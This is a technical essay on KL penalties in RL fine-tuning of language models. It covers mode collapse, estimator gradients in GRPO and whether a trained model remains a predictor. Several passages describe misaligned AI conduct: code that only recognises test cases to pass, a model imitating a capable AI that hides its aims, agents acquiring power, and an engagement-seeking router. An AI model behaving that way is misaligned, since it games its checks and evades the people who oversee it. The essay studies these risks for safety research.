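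GX-Chen and colleagues describe β as controlling the choice between common responses with lower rewards and rare ones with higher rewards. In one simulation, two groups of responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference's log-probabilities for them were −4.05 and −5.95. As β decreases, the target should switch from favoring the first group to favoring the second at the reward gap divided by the log-probability gap, β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132. The trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

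When two responses have equal rewards, β drops out of the ratio of their probabilities under the target distribution. If the reference model is 15 times as likely to produce one correct solution as another, the target is too, at every β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they want every high-reward response to have a high probability. Korbak and colleagues want to preserve the original distribution, so it is a success by their standard.

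The two papers therefore agree on the mathematics. Variety at the optimum depends on the reward gap between good responses, divided by β. A gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by 2.7 at β = 0.1, which leaves plenty of variety, but by 22,000 at β = 0.01. When rewards tie exactly, the target is as varied as the reference model's correct answers. The claim that the penalty prevents collapse holds when β is large compared with the gaps, or when rewards tie and the reference is varied. It fails at the small values of β common in practice if good responses differ even slightly in reward.

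Penalizing the forward KL doesn't avoid the problem. The optimum is then

β ρ(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again leave the reference's proportions unchanged. If every other response earns at least 0.1 less than the best one, then at β = 0.001 each keeps less than 1% of its reference probability, so the best response has more than 99% of the total.

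Other researchers do blame the direction of the KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has overlooked alternatives to the reverse KL, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety to the reverse KL's tendency to settle on one high-probability region of a target. In a simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues fitted distributions to a target with two peaks. A single bell curve settled on one peak under the reverse KL and spread across both under the forward KL, while a flexible distribution matched both peaks either way. This suggests that direction matters when the policy can't match its target, as in the five-response example, but changing it can't add variety that the target lacks.

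### Rescaling the reward

If the target is the problem, one solution is to change the reward that defines it. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for a good response and choose as an anchor, z, the good response that the reference model finds most likely. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · ( ln ρ(z) − ln ρ(y) ).

Multiplying exp(reward/β) by ρ(y) cancels the reference probability and leaves ρ(z)·exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good response. Rarer responses get a bonus that exactly offsets their lower reference probability. For the solution that was 15 times less common, the bonus at β = 0.001 is only 0.0027. The method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes its anchor from the current batch and needs only a few extra lines of code. It relies heavily on the threshold, because every response that passes it, however strange, has the same target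 probability.

The gains on realistic tasks were moderate. In one test, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with a reward model on ordinary chat prompts. A second reward model then scored its answers to a separate set of prompts. The score was 1.32 with GRPO, 1.45 with MARA and the reverse KL, and 1.60 with MARA and the forward KL. The number of clearly different answers in ten samples was 4.01 before training and 3.96 after GRPO. MARA raised it to 4.14 with the reverse KL and 4.62 with the forward KL, but the standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward-KL increase was larger than the error. On a measure of variety in meaning, every method scored below the model before this training. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more distinct high-scoring molecules within the same budget.

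The clearest result came from a much simpler task, in which GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With the ordinary penalty, every run except one ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favored. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often.

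The target distribution alone can't explain this collapse. With equal rewards, the two numbers should stay in the reference model's proportions, but a minority of runs settled on 2, the number the reference model considers less likely. Something in the training process must also push toward a single answer.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They analyze exact gradient steps on expected reward for a policy with one adjustable score per outcome. The log-ratio of outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

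pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the rest are wrong. The average reward is 0.4, so a is 0.6 for both, but the rates are 0.18 and 0.06. The more common answer pulls ahead although both are equally good. An early lead that arises by chance grows in the same way, which would account for the runs that settled on 2.

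This drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because a shrinks with them. The KL penalty pulls the ratio back toward the reference's with a strength proportional to β, so a run with a small β can stay far from its optimum for a long time. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the sampled group. In a grid world with four equally good regions, GRPO ended up in one of them, while GRPO with this correction covered all four.

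## Whether an anchored model is still a predictor

On the Bayesian reading, a policy at the optimum of the penalized objective still predicts text, behaving as the pretrained distribution would if an extra condition held. It differs from a system that selects outputs for their consequences. This difference matters for safety because developers can change what a predictor does by changing the condition, whereas an agent with its own goal would keep pursuing that goal.

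Evan Hubinger and four coauthors, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, gave the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" to the claim that RLHF produces a predictor under some condition and not an agent. They thought it plausible but uncertain. The case for it, and for finding it reassuring, needs five premises:

1. The pretrained model is a predictor.
2. The optimum of the penalized objective is that predictor under a condition.
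3. Training gets close to the optimum.
4. β is large enough that the condition isn't extreme.
5. The text that meets the condition doesn't come from an author with dangerous goals.

A model that doesn't satisfy the last premise could still be a predictor, but predicting a dangerous agent's next action can do as much harm as the action itself.

### The model before RL

Hubinger and colleagues compare a training corpus to the view from a camera. The camera is everything that lies between the world and the data, including what people post online, what the scrapers collect and what the filters remove. A predictive model represents the world in some way and uses that to predict what the camera would show next. A prompt adds an observation, and the model infers whatever would explain it. For example, if the prompt reports that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the model infers that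 the treasure was already there yesterday. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that the model is myopic, so it never picks an early word to make later words easier to predict.

Low prediction error doesn't prove that a network has prediction as its goal. An agent with another goal might predict well during training only to avoid being changed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* replies that prediction is an unusually simple goal. A network that already models the world needs little extra machinery to aim at the next token, while "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot to specify, so a deceptive goal has less of a simplicity advantage over prediction than over satisfying human preferences. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) judged that experience had supported this argument and lowered his probability that pretraining alone would cause catastrophic misalignment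 from 5–10% to 1–5%.

A more practical problem is that the reference model is often not the pretrained model. Hubinger and colleagues expected supervised fine-tuning to be mostly harmless when its data resembles pretraining data. They were warier of training on a model's own outputs, or on data selected for something other than how well it represents the world, because the way developers collected such data doesn't correspond to any way of observing the world. A reference model that has already had preference training was trained in one of these ways. A strong penalty then keeps the policy close to a model that may not itself be a predictor.

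### Every policy fits some condition

For a given reward, the optimum is exactly the reward-tilted reference. The trouble is that this description fits too much. Take any policy π that gives no probability to responses the reference model ρ rules out, and define the reward as

r(y) = β · ln[ π(y) / ρ(y) ].

Multiplying ρ(y) by exp(r(y)/β) then gives π(y). Every such policy, including one that schemes toward a goal, is therefore the reference tilted by some reward, so we can't use the formula to tell a predictor from an agent.

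The hypothesis is substantive only if the condition is something the pretrained model could infer about the source of a text and the policy also applies it to prompts outside the training set. The objective doesn't determine how the policy treats those prompts, because its optimum for each prompt doesn't depend on the others.

Some rewards correspond to a clear condition. If a model generates camera images and gets a reward of 1 whenever a cat is in the frame, maximizing the reward amounts to conditioning on a cat being there. Hubinger and colleagues contrast this with rewarding images that people find beautiful, where the condition is less clear. The model might learn that the world is more beautiful than its training data suggested, learn one rater's taste, or predict someone who wants that rater's approval.

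Helpfulness has the same ambiguity. "This is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" can both account for every highly rated answer. If they make the training responses equally likely, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged from pretraining, however many responses raters score. Ratings can distinguish the two only where a pretender would behave differently, which may never happen in training.

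The paper suggests a partial remedy, which is to ask people how likely an output is to have some yes-or-no property and use the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Where that isn't possible, a bounded reward at least limits the size of the update. Either change makes the condition better defined, but we still can't tell from it whether the predicted author is sincere.

Some evidence suggests that models sometimes generalize as if they had inferred something about whoever wrote their training examples. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly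 asked for insecure code. We would expect this if training works like conditioning, because writing bad code on request is no sign of malice. But the comparison varies what the examples imply about their author, not the strength of a KL penalty, so it supports the general idea of training as conditioning more than the claim about anchoring.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

In a discussion of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a reply to a reader's question conceded that RL with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update only in the limit, after enough steps to converge. The reply left for future work the question of how fast language models converge.

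Hubinger and colleagues treated mode collapse, in which a policy settles on a few kinds of response, as a sign that real runs miss the Bayesian optimum and might also miss it in more worrying ways. That inference looks weaker now that GX-Chen and colleagues have shown that the optimum itself can be collapsed when β is small. Their test with two equally rewarded numbers is better evidence that runs miss the optimum, because the policies collapsed even though the optimum was diverse.

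Even a policy with the right output probabilities on the training prompts could be computing them as an agent rather than a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes two ways this could happen. The first assumes that the result depends on the path training takes. A pretrained model needs some machinery for planning toward goals in order to predict people. RL might begin by making the model predict a helpful agent, then remove the rest of the prediction and leave the planning machinery directly controlling the output. The second assumes that the result depends mainly on which solution is simplest. A prompt supplies the condition for a pretrained model's predictions, but after RL the network has to store the condition in its parameters. If the right condition is complicated, an agent that has a simple goal and works out how to earn reward could be the simpler solution.

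The penalty helps more with the first route. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that KL regularization, or mixing pretraining updates into RL, could force the model to stay capable of general prediction. The pretraining updates seem the more direct safeguard, because the KL penalty covers only the policy's responses to RL prompts. Neither method rules out a network that predicts web text well and pursues a goal when it detects a task.

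Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, which they call a router. If a developer trains an assistant to keep users engaged, the network might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. No character has engagement as its goal, and every reply still resembles something a character would write, but the system as a whole pursues engagement.

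### How strong a condition

A reader of *Conditioning Predictive Models* suspected that the KL penalties used in practice are far too weak for training to match an ordinary Bayesian update, and compared the result to updating on a dataset with 50 copies of each example. Suppose two replies are equally likely under the pretrained model, their probabilities of being acceptable are 0.9 and 0.8, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. At β = 1, the policy favors the better reply by 9 to 8. At β = 0.02, which counts the evidence 50 times, the odds are about 360 to 1. If the 0.9 was a rater's mistake, the policy will still choose that reply over the other almost every time.

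With pass/fail rewards, a small β is easier to interpret, because the target distribution approaches the reference model conditioned on passing. But an accurate prediction of passing text can be unwelcome. Suppose that, on a hard programming problem, the reference model writes a real solution once in 10,000 attempts, and once in 1,000 writes code that only recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. Both pass and earn a reward of 1, so the target distribution makes the test-specific code ten times as likely as a real solution.

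| Distribution | Fails | Real solution | Recognizes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 99.89% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Target at β = 1 | 99.7% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Target at β = 0.2 | 86% | 1.3% | 13% |
| Target at β = 0.1 | 4% | 9% | 87% |

Everything in the table is consistent with conditioning. Given only that some code passed, the fake solution is ten times as likely as the real one, regardless of β. A large β keeps both kinds of passing code rare. On an easier problem that the reference model solves honestly 30% of the time, the ratio would be 300 to 1 in favor of the real solution. When a condition is harder to meet by ordinary means, unusual ways of meeting it make up more of the target distribution.

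Developers can also limit the update by stopping training at a chosen KL. The proof that penalized RL approximates a Bayesian update doesn't cover early stopping, but Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the choice between an explicit penalty and early stopping may matter little in practice. They cited experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL without improving the quality the score was meant to measure. They also noted that the higher score shows that the penalized runs learned a different policy, and that the hypothesis is about how that policy generalizes, not how much reward it earns.

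### Whose text the model predicts

One objection applies even if the first four premises hold. In the discussion of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a commenter agreed that purely predictive training yields a predictor, but objected that users would immediately ask it to predict what an intelligent agent would do to reach some goal. A good prediction would include the agent's attempts to gain power.

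Hubinger adds that the predicted author can change as the model improves. A weak model would imitate a superintelligent AI badly, so RL won't favor the imitation. A stronger model does it better and gets more reward. Training could then shift the model from imitating characters who resemble the AIs of fiction, whose misbehavior is easy to spot, to predicting how a very capable AI would behave. That behavior might include hiding its aims.

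Another commenter on the essay replied that pretraining data contains hardly any behavior by misaligned superintelligences, so reaching such a character would take an enormous amount of selection. Hubinger answered that developers will apply that much. He also expected the range of plausible misaligned characters to change continuously as capability increases.

The penalty can slow this shift only to the extent that such characters are rare under the reference model. If a capable and an incapable schemer are equally common there, the penalty does nothing to hold back whichever one earns more reward.

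It still makes some difference whether a dangerous agent is the model itself or a character it predicts. A developer who finds that a predictor is imitating a schemer can try a different prompt or reward, and the predictor has no goals of its own that depend on the outcome. This doesn't help if the character acts before anyone notices the imitation.

### When the world writes part of the text

Tool use makes the line between predicting and choosing harder to draw. With the tools' behavior held fixed, the policy's target for a single command a, followed by a reward that depends on the result, is proportional to

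ρ(a) · exp( E[r | a] / β ),

where E[r | a] is the average reward after that command.

Suppose the reference model writes command A 90% of the time and command B 10% of the time. On a particular server, A succeeds in 20% of cases and B in 80%, and success earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.2, the target gives B a probability of 69%. If an engineer reconfigures the server so that the success rates swap, B's target probability falls to 0.6%. The pretrained text distribution is the same in both cases, so this drop comes entirely from the change in the commands' consequences.

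One could describe the target as a prediction of an author who knows the server and tends to choose commands that work. Such an author is goal-directed, so under this description the model is still a predictor only in the sense that it predicts an agent. The anchor still affects which commands the model chooses, since without ρ the best policy would always choose the command with the higher success rate.

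O'Donoghue and colleagues emphasize that an RL agent has to consider how its actions affect its later observations as well as its later rewards. In a longer task, for example, running a diagnostic may earn no reward itself but improve the next ten commands. Over hundreds of steps, acquiring money, access or information can help in the same way, whatever the final goal is.

Hubinger thinks that a relatively small amount of RL draws out a character already present in the pretrained model, and that this still largely described developers' training in late 2025. He thinks enough RL on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit, would probably create coherent agents. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20–25%, higher than for either of the other two sources he considered, and in 2025 he still thought it the most concerning.

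### A policy or a generative model

Alignment researchers discussing the argument of Korbak and colleagues disagreed about why anyone should want a model to stay close to web text. One participant considered staying close a stopgap, and argued that a model should usually give the output that looks best given what it knows, while developers should put whatever they care about, including variety, into the reward. On this view, the penalty is useful during optimization because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

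Another participant wanted the trained model to be a true conditional of the original one. Developers may never be able to give reliable feedback on whether a model answers hard questions truthfully, and in that case staying close to existing data protects against optimizing for mistakes in the feedback. Staying close to the data is also part of the goal for someone who wants a model that predicts the world.

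A third view was that almost any method would work as long as it controlled how much the policy changed, at least for the modest amounts of optimization then in use. On this view, PPO's limits on each update could replace the KL term entirely if the settings were well chosen. Training could succeed this way without the result being a conditional of the pretrained model, because limiting each update doesn't define a target distribution.

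People who hold the first two positions disagree mainly about how good feedback will become. Pulling the policy back toward web text lowers performance when the reward is accurate, but it can help even at the end of training if the reward is flawed and the reference model is a better guide. On tasks beyond anything in its training data, the reference model may offer little guidance worth preserving.

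The dispute also depends on what the model is for. A question-answering system benefits from accurate probabilities. Pretraining pushes a model toward them, but maximizing expected reward does not, so a policy may assign 90% to an answer only because training reinforced it. For an agent that operates software, it is arguably enough to choose the single best action in each situation.

### Evidence from trained models

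*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that RLHF models predict ordinary text worse than base models do, and that fine-tuning them to recover the skill didn't fully restore it. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between planning long answers and predicting arbitrary documents. RLHF models put much of their probability on particular stretches of text, which serve as a blueprint for a long answer, but predicting arbitrary documents requires preserving the real uncertainty about what comes next.

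A strong condition alone could produce the blueprints, since an assistant with a house style repeats the same phrases. Poorer prediction of unrelated documents is harder to explain this way, because learning how an assistant answers questions shouldn't change how well a model predicts a newspaper article. But getting worse at prediction isn't evidence of a goal either. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its model's calibration, the match between its probabilities and how often it is right, also got worse after RLHF.

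In a test closer to the question, Marks and colleagues wrote a user message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads led to a dice problem of a kind the model prefers, and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The bias toward the preferred task appeared across 50 versions of the message, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

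A coin flip doesn't depend on what an assistant would like to do, so a predictor should stay near even odds. Marks and colleagues conclude that the view of fine-tuning as conditioning is somewhat too strong. A defender of that view could propose a condition under which harmful tasks rarely appear in the transcript, but adjusting the condition to fit each new result brings back the problem that every policy fits some condition. The bias also doesn't show that the model has a plan, since writing "heads" gains it nothing outside the text.

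Other observations by the same researchers favor the view that the model is still a predictor. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a Python notebook file, much as a pretrained model might. They also report that their account of models as characters didn't become noticeably less useful during 2025, even though developers scaled up post-training considerably. *The Persona Selection Model* leaves open whether this will last as RL grows, and one commenter described a scenario where RL eventually uses more computing power than pretraining.

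These comparisons are between a finished model and its base, which are separated by several stages of training. They can show that post-training changed how the model predicts, but not how much of the change a larger β would have prevented. To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers would have to train copies of one base model on the same tasks at several values of β and record the KL each run reached. They could then measure how well each copy predicts unseen human text, its coin-flip bias, and how persistently it pursues an objective after the instructions or the reward change. They would need to measure both prediction and persistence, because a model can predict web text well and still act as an agent when it has tools. They would also have to compare runs at equal task success, since a copy that barely learned the task would look like a predictor just because RL had hardly changed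 it.

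## Direction of the KL and how it is estimated

An experiment that varies β tests the KL penalty only if the training code applies that penalty. Standard GRPO code applies a different one, and a version that looks simpler applies none on average. Which penalty the code applies depends on which formula estimates the KL from samples and whether the estimate goes into the reward or the loss.

### What each direction punishes

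Suppose a reference model answers a question in English 49.5% of the time, in French 49.5% of the time, and in a jumble of the two 1% of the time. One policy has drifted toward English and almost never uses French. Another still uses both languages equally but produces the jumble in 30% of its answers.

| Distribution | English | Jumble | French | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
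| Reference model | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly English | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Often jumbled | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

The reverse KL is lower for the English policy, and the forward KL is lower for the jumbled one. The reverse KL averages over the policy's own answers, so the English policy's loss of French adds little to it. The jumble adds a lot, because the jumbled policy produces it 30 times as often as the reference model does. The forward KL averages over the reference model's answers, half of which are in French, and the English policy produces French about 50 times less often than the reference model does. If the English policy stopped producing French and the jumble completely, its reverse KL would rise only to 0.70, but its forward KL would be infinite.

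A reverse-KL penalty mainly discourages the policy from generating text that the reference model gives low probability, while a forward-KL penalty mainly discourages it from giving low probability to text that the reference model often generates. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that the reverse KL is easier to estimate, because RL training already samples from the policy.

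The direction of the KL matters only once a reward pulls the policy away from the reference. In the earlier one-token example, where only A earns a reward, the best policy at β = 1 gives A a probability of 73% under the reverse KL and 71% under the forward KL. The gap is much larger at β = 0.1, where B has a probability of 4.8% under the forward KL but only 0.005% under the reverse.

### Estimating the KL from samples

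To estimate the KL, training code computes a number for each sampled token and averages the results. John Schulman compared three formulas for that number in a 2020 blog post, and the field still uses his names for them. With δ = ρ(y)/π(y), they are

k1 = −ln δ

k2 = ½ (ln δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − ln δ.

k1 is the plain log-ratio, whose average is the KL itself. k2 is never negative, but its average is only close to the KL when the two models are close. k3 is k1 plus the term δ − 1. Over the policy's samples, δ has an average of Σ π · (ρ/π) = Σ ρ = 1, so the extra term averages zero and k3 has the same average as k1. It is also never negative, because ln δ can't exceed δ − 1.

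The extra term in k3 cancels most of k1's noise when the policy is near the reference. For a policy of (0.55, 0.45) and a reference of (0.5, 0.5), the KL is 0.005 nats. A single k1 value has a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty times the KL, while a single k3 value has a standard deviation of 0.0007. For a policy of (0.9, 0.1) and the same reference, k3 is about as noisy as k1, with standard deviations of 0.67 and 0.66 respectively.

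When the two distributions are further apart, k3 can be much worse than k1. Liu and colleagues estimated the KL between a narrow normal distribution and a wide one, where the true value was 1.134. In four runs of 10,000 samples, k1 always came within 0.01 of the true value, while k3 gave averages between 0.66 and 0.98. k3 is still unbiased here, but its variance is infinite because very rare samples have an enormous δ. A finite vocabulary rules out infinite variance for a single token, but the same kind of error can still arise when the policy has nearly stopped using a token that the reference uses often.

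### Why the right value can have the wrong gradient

If the estimate goes into the reward, the code treats it as a constant and subtracts β times the estimate from the sample's score. The RL update then makes samples with large estimates less likely. If the estimate goes into the loss, the code adds β times the estimate to the loss and differentiates the estimate with respect to the model's parameters.

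These aren't two routes to the same gradient. The average of an estimator k is Σ π(y) k(y), and the parameters affect it in two ways, by changing how often the policy produces each y and by changing the value of k for that y. The product rule gives one term for each:

∇E[k] = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇ln π ].

Automatic differentiation doesn't differentiate through the sampling step, so putting the estimate in the loss yields only the first term of the gradient. Putting it in the reward instead yields only the second. An estimator whose average is correct for all parameter values can therefore still give the wrong gradient.

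Each case uses the fact that ∇ln π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The average is Σ π · (∇π/π) = Σ ∇π = ∇Σ π, which is zero because Σ π always equals 1.

The reference model doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so it drops out when we differentiate k1. That leaves ∇k1 = ∇ln π, which averages to zero over samples from the policy. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference. The whole gradient of the reverse KL is E[k1 ∇ln π]. Policy gradient methods produce this term when k1 is a penalty in the reward, so k1 belongs there.

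The chain rule gives ∇k2 = ln(π/ρ) · ∇ln π = k1 · ∇ln π, which is the same expression that k1 produces in the reward. So using k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient of the reverse KL, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself.

For k3, ∇k3 = (1 − δ) · ∇ln π. The 1 contributes nothing on average, which leaves

−Σ π · (ρ/π) · ∇ln π = −Σ ρ · ∇ln π = ∇KL(ρ || π).

GRPO puts the k3 estimator in the loss. The value of k3 estimates the reverse KL, but its gradient is that of the forward KL, so the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference by reducing the forward KL.

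Tang and Munos, who call that direction "reverse", regard the pull as accidental and the implementation as a bug. The pull comes entirely from δ − 1, a term meant to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number λ leaves the estimate unbiased but multiplies the strength of the regularization by λ, so setting λ = 0 removes the regularization.

The running example, with policy (0.9, 0.1) and reference (0.5, 0.5), confirms the algebra. The gradient is with respect to the logit, which is the log-odds of A. The derivative of ln π(A) is 0.1, and the derivative of ln π(B) is −0.9.

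| Estimator | Value after A | Value after B | Average value | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

The true reverse KL is 0.368 and its gradient is 0.198. The gradient of the forward KL is 0.400. Training moves the logit against the gradient, so a positive number in the last two columns means that the policy moves back toward the reference.

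k3 in the reward has a negative gradient here, so this "penalty" drives the policy further from the reference. The policy already uses B too rarely, which makes k3 large whenever B appears. An RL update lowers the probability of anything with a large penalty, and B becomes rarer still. Using k3 in both places would be correct, since 0.400 − 0.202 = 0.198.

The estimators also differ in how large a gradient they give individual samples. When used in the loss, k2 multiplies ∇ln π by ln(π/ρ), and k3 multiplies it by 1 − ρ/π. When the policy makes a token 100 times as likely as the reference does, these factors are 4.6 and 0.99. When it makes the token 100 times less likely, they are −4.6 and −99. Liu and colleagues therefore expect k3 to give only a weak correction when the policy overuses a token, and to produce occasional very large updates when the policy samples a token it has made much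 less likely than the reference does.

In the two-token example, B accounts for 90% of k3's average gradient. In 43% of eight-sample batches, B never appears, and the estimated gradient is then 0.044 instead of the average 0.400. This helps explain why k3 can look like the weaker penalty in practice even though it has the larger average gradient here.

### How early tokens affect later divergence

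An early token in a response influences what the policy writes afterwards, and so how far the later text diverges from the reference. Summing a separate KL loss for each token ignores this influence. According to Tang and Munos, such a loss gives at best part of the gradient of the response-level KL, even when each token's own gradient is correct.

The part of the gradient that a token-by-token loss misses can be larger than the part it includes. Suppose the first token is the A or B of the example, and that the text after A diverges from the reference by 10 more nats while the text after B doesn't diverge at all. Raising the logit of A increases its probability at a rate of 0.09, so it increases the later KL at a rate of 0.9. The full gradient for that logit is 1.098, but a token-by-token loss gives only 0.198. With k1 in the reward, the code can credit each token with the penalties that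 come after it, as it does with later rewards.

The token-by-token loss also limits what GRPO's forward KL can preserve, because it compares next-token probabilities only at positions in text that the policy wrote. If the policy stops answering in French, the loss still pulls the first token back toward French. But it does nothing to preserve the quality of the French that would have followed, because no French text appears in the batch.

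Moving k1 into the reward causes a different problem for GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. When every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their KL penalties, and the division scales these differences up to the size of ordinary advantages, however small β is. Liu and colleagues give an example in which rewards of 0.99999 and 1.00001 become advantages of about −0.87 and +0.87.

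In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried subtracting the KL from the reward before GRPO's normalization. They tested this on three Qwen3 base models of 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, and training collapsed every time. They attribute the collapse to GRPO's objective. With pass/fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximize 2 arcsin √p, where p is the success rate, instead of p. Because that function isn't linear, subtracting the KL before the division gives a different objective from subtracting it afterwards. Their alternative, FRPO, computes the normalized advantage from the checker's rewards alone, then subtracts β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end of the response.

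### Samples from an older policy

The derivations so far assume that the samples come from the current policy π. In practice, code often makes several updates on one batch, or generates new responses while training continues, so the samples come from a slightly older policy μ. To estimate an average over π from these samples, the code has to multiply each sample's value by the importance weight w = π(y)/μ(y).

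GRPO applies this weight to the reward term, subject to clipping. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO omits the weight from the KL term. A KL estimate that is part of the reward gets the weight automatically.

Suppose the sampling policy was (0.8, 0.2) and the current policy is (0.9, 0.1). B is then twice as common in the batch as it would be under the current policy, and the average gradient of k3 in the loss is 0.756 instead of 0.400. The average gradient of k1 in the loss is −0.1 instead of zero, which pushes the policy away from its own recent samples and, in this case, further from the reference.

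Zhang and colleagues propose replacing k3 with w · k3. The code should differentiate through w as well as k3, because w contains the current policy's probability. The average of w · k3 over the old samples then equals the reverse KL for every setting of the parameters, so its gradient is the reverse-KL gradient, 0.198. This fixes both the direction of GRPO's penalty and the sampling mismatch. If the code treats w as a constant, it fixes only the mismatch, and the gradient is the forward-KL gradient, 0.400. The two gradients differ even when the samples are fresh and w equals 1, because w still has a gradient.

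Zhang and colleagues report accuracy up to 6 percentage points higher than that of DAPO, a GRPO variant without a KL penalty, on the AIME mathematics competitions of 2024 and 2025. Their method also limits large importance weights and updates the reference model during training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the corrected KL term.

This correction works token by token. An exact correction for whole responses would multiply the ratios of all the tokens, and the product is extremely noisy. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000. Shah and colleagues therefore note that none of the usual combinations of estimator and placement gives an unbiased response-level gradient with old samples, and compare the combinations by experiment instead.

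### What happens in training runs

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with each estimator in the loss, using 7,300 mathematics problems, fresh samples and β = 0.5. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent.

| Training | 7B, mathematics | 7B, general reasoning | 1.5B, mathematics | 1.5B, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
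| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

As the theory predicts, k1 in the loss behaves much like no penalty, even with a large β. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter model with k1 in the loss drifted further from the reference than the one without a penalty, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the added noise. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did and made training steadier, but it didn't produce better scores. Both k2 and k3 held back learning considerably at this β.

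Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with four values of β from 0.05 to 1, using each starting model as its own reference. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, which fits the negative gradient in the two-token example. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable in several runs, including the Llama runs at every β except 0.1. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

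Of these two, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores on two mathematics tests were on average 6% higher in relative terms than with k3 in the loss, and its scores on college physics, chemistry and biology were 19% higher. Llama's scores were 16% higher in mathematics and 4% higher in the sciences. Shah and colleagues also tried using each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which should give the correct gradient, and both versions beat k3 in the loss alone.

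The comparison is weakened by using the same β for both methods, because the resulting penalties can differ in strength. In the two-token example, k3's average gradient in the loss is twice the correct one. Smaller values of β also gave better scores with either method, so k3 might have done worse partly because it restricted the policy more. Comparing runs that reached the same KL would separate the effect of the penalty's direction from the effect of its strength. Shah and colleagues found that the forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as it should, but they couldn't explain the difference in scores.

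Tang and Munos came closer to such a comparison by plotting reward against the KL reached. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH. With β = 0.001, using k3 in the loss gave a curve similar to that of the correct gradient. They suggest this is because the policy stayed near its reference, where the forward and reverse KL are almost equal. With k1 in the loss, the policy reached a given reward only at a higher KL, whatever the β.

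The choice mattered much more when the two models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL on the smaller model's own samples. Putting k3 in the loss lowered the reverse KL only slightly. The correct token-level gradient lowered it more, and the full response-level gradient did so faster.

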